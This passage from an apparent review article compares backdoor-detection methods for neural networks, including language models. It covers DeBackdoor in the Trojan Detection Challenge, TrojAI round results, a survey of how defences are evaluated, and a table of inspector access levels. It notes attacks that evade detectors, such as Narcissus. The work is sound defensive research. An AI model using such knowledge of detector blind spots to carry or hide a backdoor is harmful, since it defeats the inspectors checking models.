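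DeBackdoor's result is impressive, but Popovic and colleagues' explanation for it is only partly convincing. They argue that the assumptions behind ABS, Neural Cleanse and MNTD do not hold in the contest, whereas DeBackdoor assumes only that a working trigger exists. They do not account for DeBackdoor's templates, two of which describe the types of trigger used in the contest (patches and blends).

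The DeBackdoor paper also credits the method's smoothed success rate for its performance. In the paper's tests, detection got worse as the objective came closer to a plain count of changed labels. The paper compares that kind of objective to the optimisation in AEVA and B3D. The comparison fits AEVA, which uses only predicted labels, but not B3D, whose cross-entropy loss already changes smoothly with the probabilities.

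The information in the templates was public, because the organisers also described the two kinds of trigger. Popovic and colleagues had a bigger advantage in testing after the contest, when they weren't limited to five submissions. They studied the effect of the batch size, number of steps and smoothing on a subset of the contest's models and adopted the values that worked best.

It is also unclear whether they used the networks on which the organisers ranked the entries. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, only the training networks had public labels in 2024. This may matter little for DeBackdoor, which doesn't learn from other models, but it makes the ranking less exact.

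The detection task had few competitors, at most 18 teams according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares several such contests. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* reports that ABS and Neural Cleanse did about as well as the organisers' MNTD baseline. The detectors that DeBackdoor outperformed had therefore all struggled with the same unusually stealthy models.

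The contest rewarded trigger reconstructions for overlap between the recovered mask and the planted one. DeBackdoor's patches overlapped well, but on the three datasets other than digits, their textures were nearly unrelated to the originals, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a similarity scale where identical textures score 1. The recovered patches usually worked better than the planted ones, so an inspector could still use them as evidence of a backdoor.

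For the contest's harder final round, the organisers released 1,000 digit classifiers with backdoors inserted by a method that had won a separate contest for evading detection (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Final Round Dataset*). They supplied no new training networks because they wanted to test existing detectors on an unfamiliar attack. Popovic and colleagues report no results for this round.

The contest shows that score access can be enough when the inspector has a suitable template, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless. A better test would compare DeBackdoor with a gradient search on the same models, using the same templates and objective.

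### Detection in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, gave teams far more access. They received model files, so they could compute gradients and read activations. The main trigger search methods used gradients, and some also trained a classifier on the reference models provided in most rounds.

Reese and colleagues list the AUROCs of methods they class as trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The best score was 0.71 in one round, for a detector of malicious network traffic, and ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 in the other 16. These figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because the list covers rounds in which the methods achieved acceptable results.

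Teams with the same access often got very different results:

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

In February 2021, the best and worst of the three differed by 0.32. Gradients and reference models clearly don't guarantee good detection.

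A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a detector's stated confidence is reliable, so the programme measured the cross-entropy of the verdicts as well. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50% likely to be backdoored" scores 0.69. Indiana University's detector scored 6.19 in August 2020, so it must have been confidently wrong about some models. In the round on large language models, two detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, but their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28. A detector that gave the right verdict a probability of about 76% every time would score 0.28.

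The value of reference models depended on how varied the suspect models were. One round of object detectors used only two architectures and one dataset, which suited classifiers trained on reference models. A later round mixed several datasets and architectures. ODSCAN, a trigger search, came first in that round with an AUROC of 0.926, and Reese and colleagues reported that it beat the next-best solution by 21.4%. Reference models still helped TopoTrigger, a gradient search from SRI. It feeds the shape, colour and success rate of the patches it recovers to a classifier, and the classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

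Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be arguably the programme's most successful approach, but they use the term broadly enough to include methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. One is SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which measures how strongly an agent's decisions depend on each part of its observation and had an AUROC of 1.00 in two rounds. Another is BAIT, which needs only token probabilities and is the programme's clearest evidence that limited access can be enough.

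### How researchers test their defences

Most published results come from models that a method's inventors trained themselves, not from either contest. Abad and colleagues examined this practice in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The papers covered detectors as well as methods that clean training data or repair models.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% were tested on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Abad and colleagues write in one place that 73% used "only" the two small datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets. The newest of the five most frequently tested attacks dates from 2021.

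Their figures on how many papers test against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and try to evade it, also conflict. The introduction says that papers "almost never" include such tests, but in the detailed count, which is the better guide, about 58% do. The share is about 67% for papers at security conferences and 55% for those at AI conferences.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used each defence's default settings because someone inspecting an unknown model has no obvious way to choose better ones. Many defences that worked on images of digits failed on ImageNet, where they left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy.

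Nearly all of these experiments concern repair and data cleaning. Abad and colleagues tested detection on a much smaller scale, applying Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN to ten models they had backdoored. The three methods generally detected successful patch attacks across architectures but missed Narcissus, which adds a faint pattern to training images without changing their labels. Detection was slightly better on ResNet18, a popular architecture in this literature, than on the others. UNICORN couldn't process greyscale digits without changes to its code.

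This test supports the complaint that success on simple patches doesn't carry over to newer attacks. It can't show which detector is best, because it used only ten backdoored models and reports no false-alarm rate. It also covered only digits and CIFAR-100, so the review provides no evidence about trigger inversion on the full ImageNet dataset.

### The access inspectors have in practice

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use any method in the first table, if they have enough computing power and data. Access is narrower when a vendor supplies a sealed program or keeps the model on its own servers:

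| How the model arrives | What the inspector can use | Methods that fit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Gradients, activations and scores | All of them | Computing power |
| Sealed program | Scores or labels | B3D, DeBackdoor, AEVA, MNTD | Running time |
| Hosted model with probabilities | Scores, sometimes only the highest | The same, plus BAIT for language models | Fees and query limits |
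| Hosted model with labels | Labels | AEVA, REStore | Far more queries |
| Hosted model with text only | Text | Feeding outputs back as inputs | Little evidence that it works |

A sealed program and a hosted model can return the same outputs but limit the inspector in different ways. Because the sealed program runs on the buyer's own computer, there is no fee per query, and a search with millions of queries may take only hours.

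Partial scores are also a problem for B3D and DeBackdoor, which need the probability of the candidate label. If a service returns only the five highest probabilities out of 1,000 classes, that probability stays hidden until the label reaches the top five. Early in the search, the inspector would learn little more than from labels alone. BAIT is less affected because it follows the most likely tokens. Providers can change what they return, so an inspector needs to check the particular model's interface before choosing a method.

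BAIT's scans of three fine-tuned OpenAI models show that users can inspect closed models, at least for backdoors with a fixed target text. Abad and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that users of closed models such as OpenAI's can't inspect the result of outside training and can only use it as it is. But most research on language models still depends on open weights. Reese and colleagues credit Meta's release of its LLaMA models in February 2023 with allowing TrojAI to begin work on large language models.

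Limited access can also be a choice. Dong and colleagues expect buyers without the expertise to hire an outside inspector, who would get only query access because the model is confidential. In TrojAI, teams submitted their detectors to a test server, which ran them on hidden models and returned the scores. A vendor could run a gradient-based detector in the same way without releasing the weights, though the buyer would have to trust that the vendor had tested the model it was selling.
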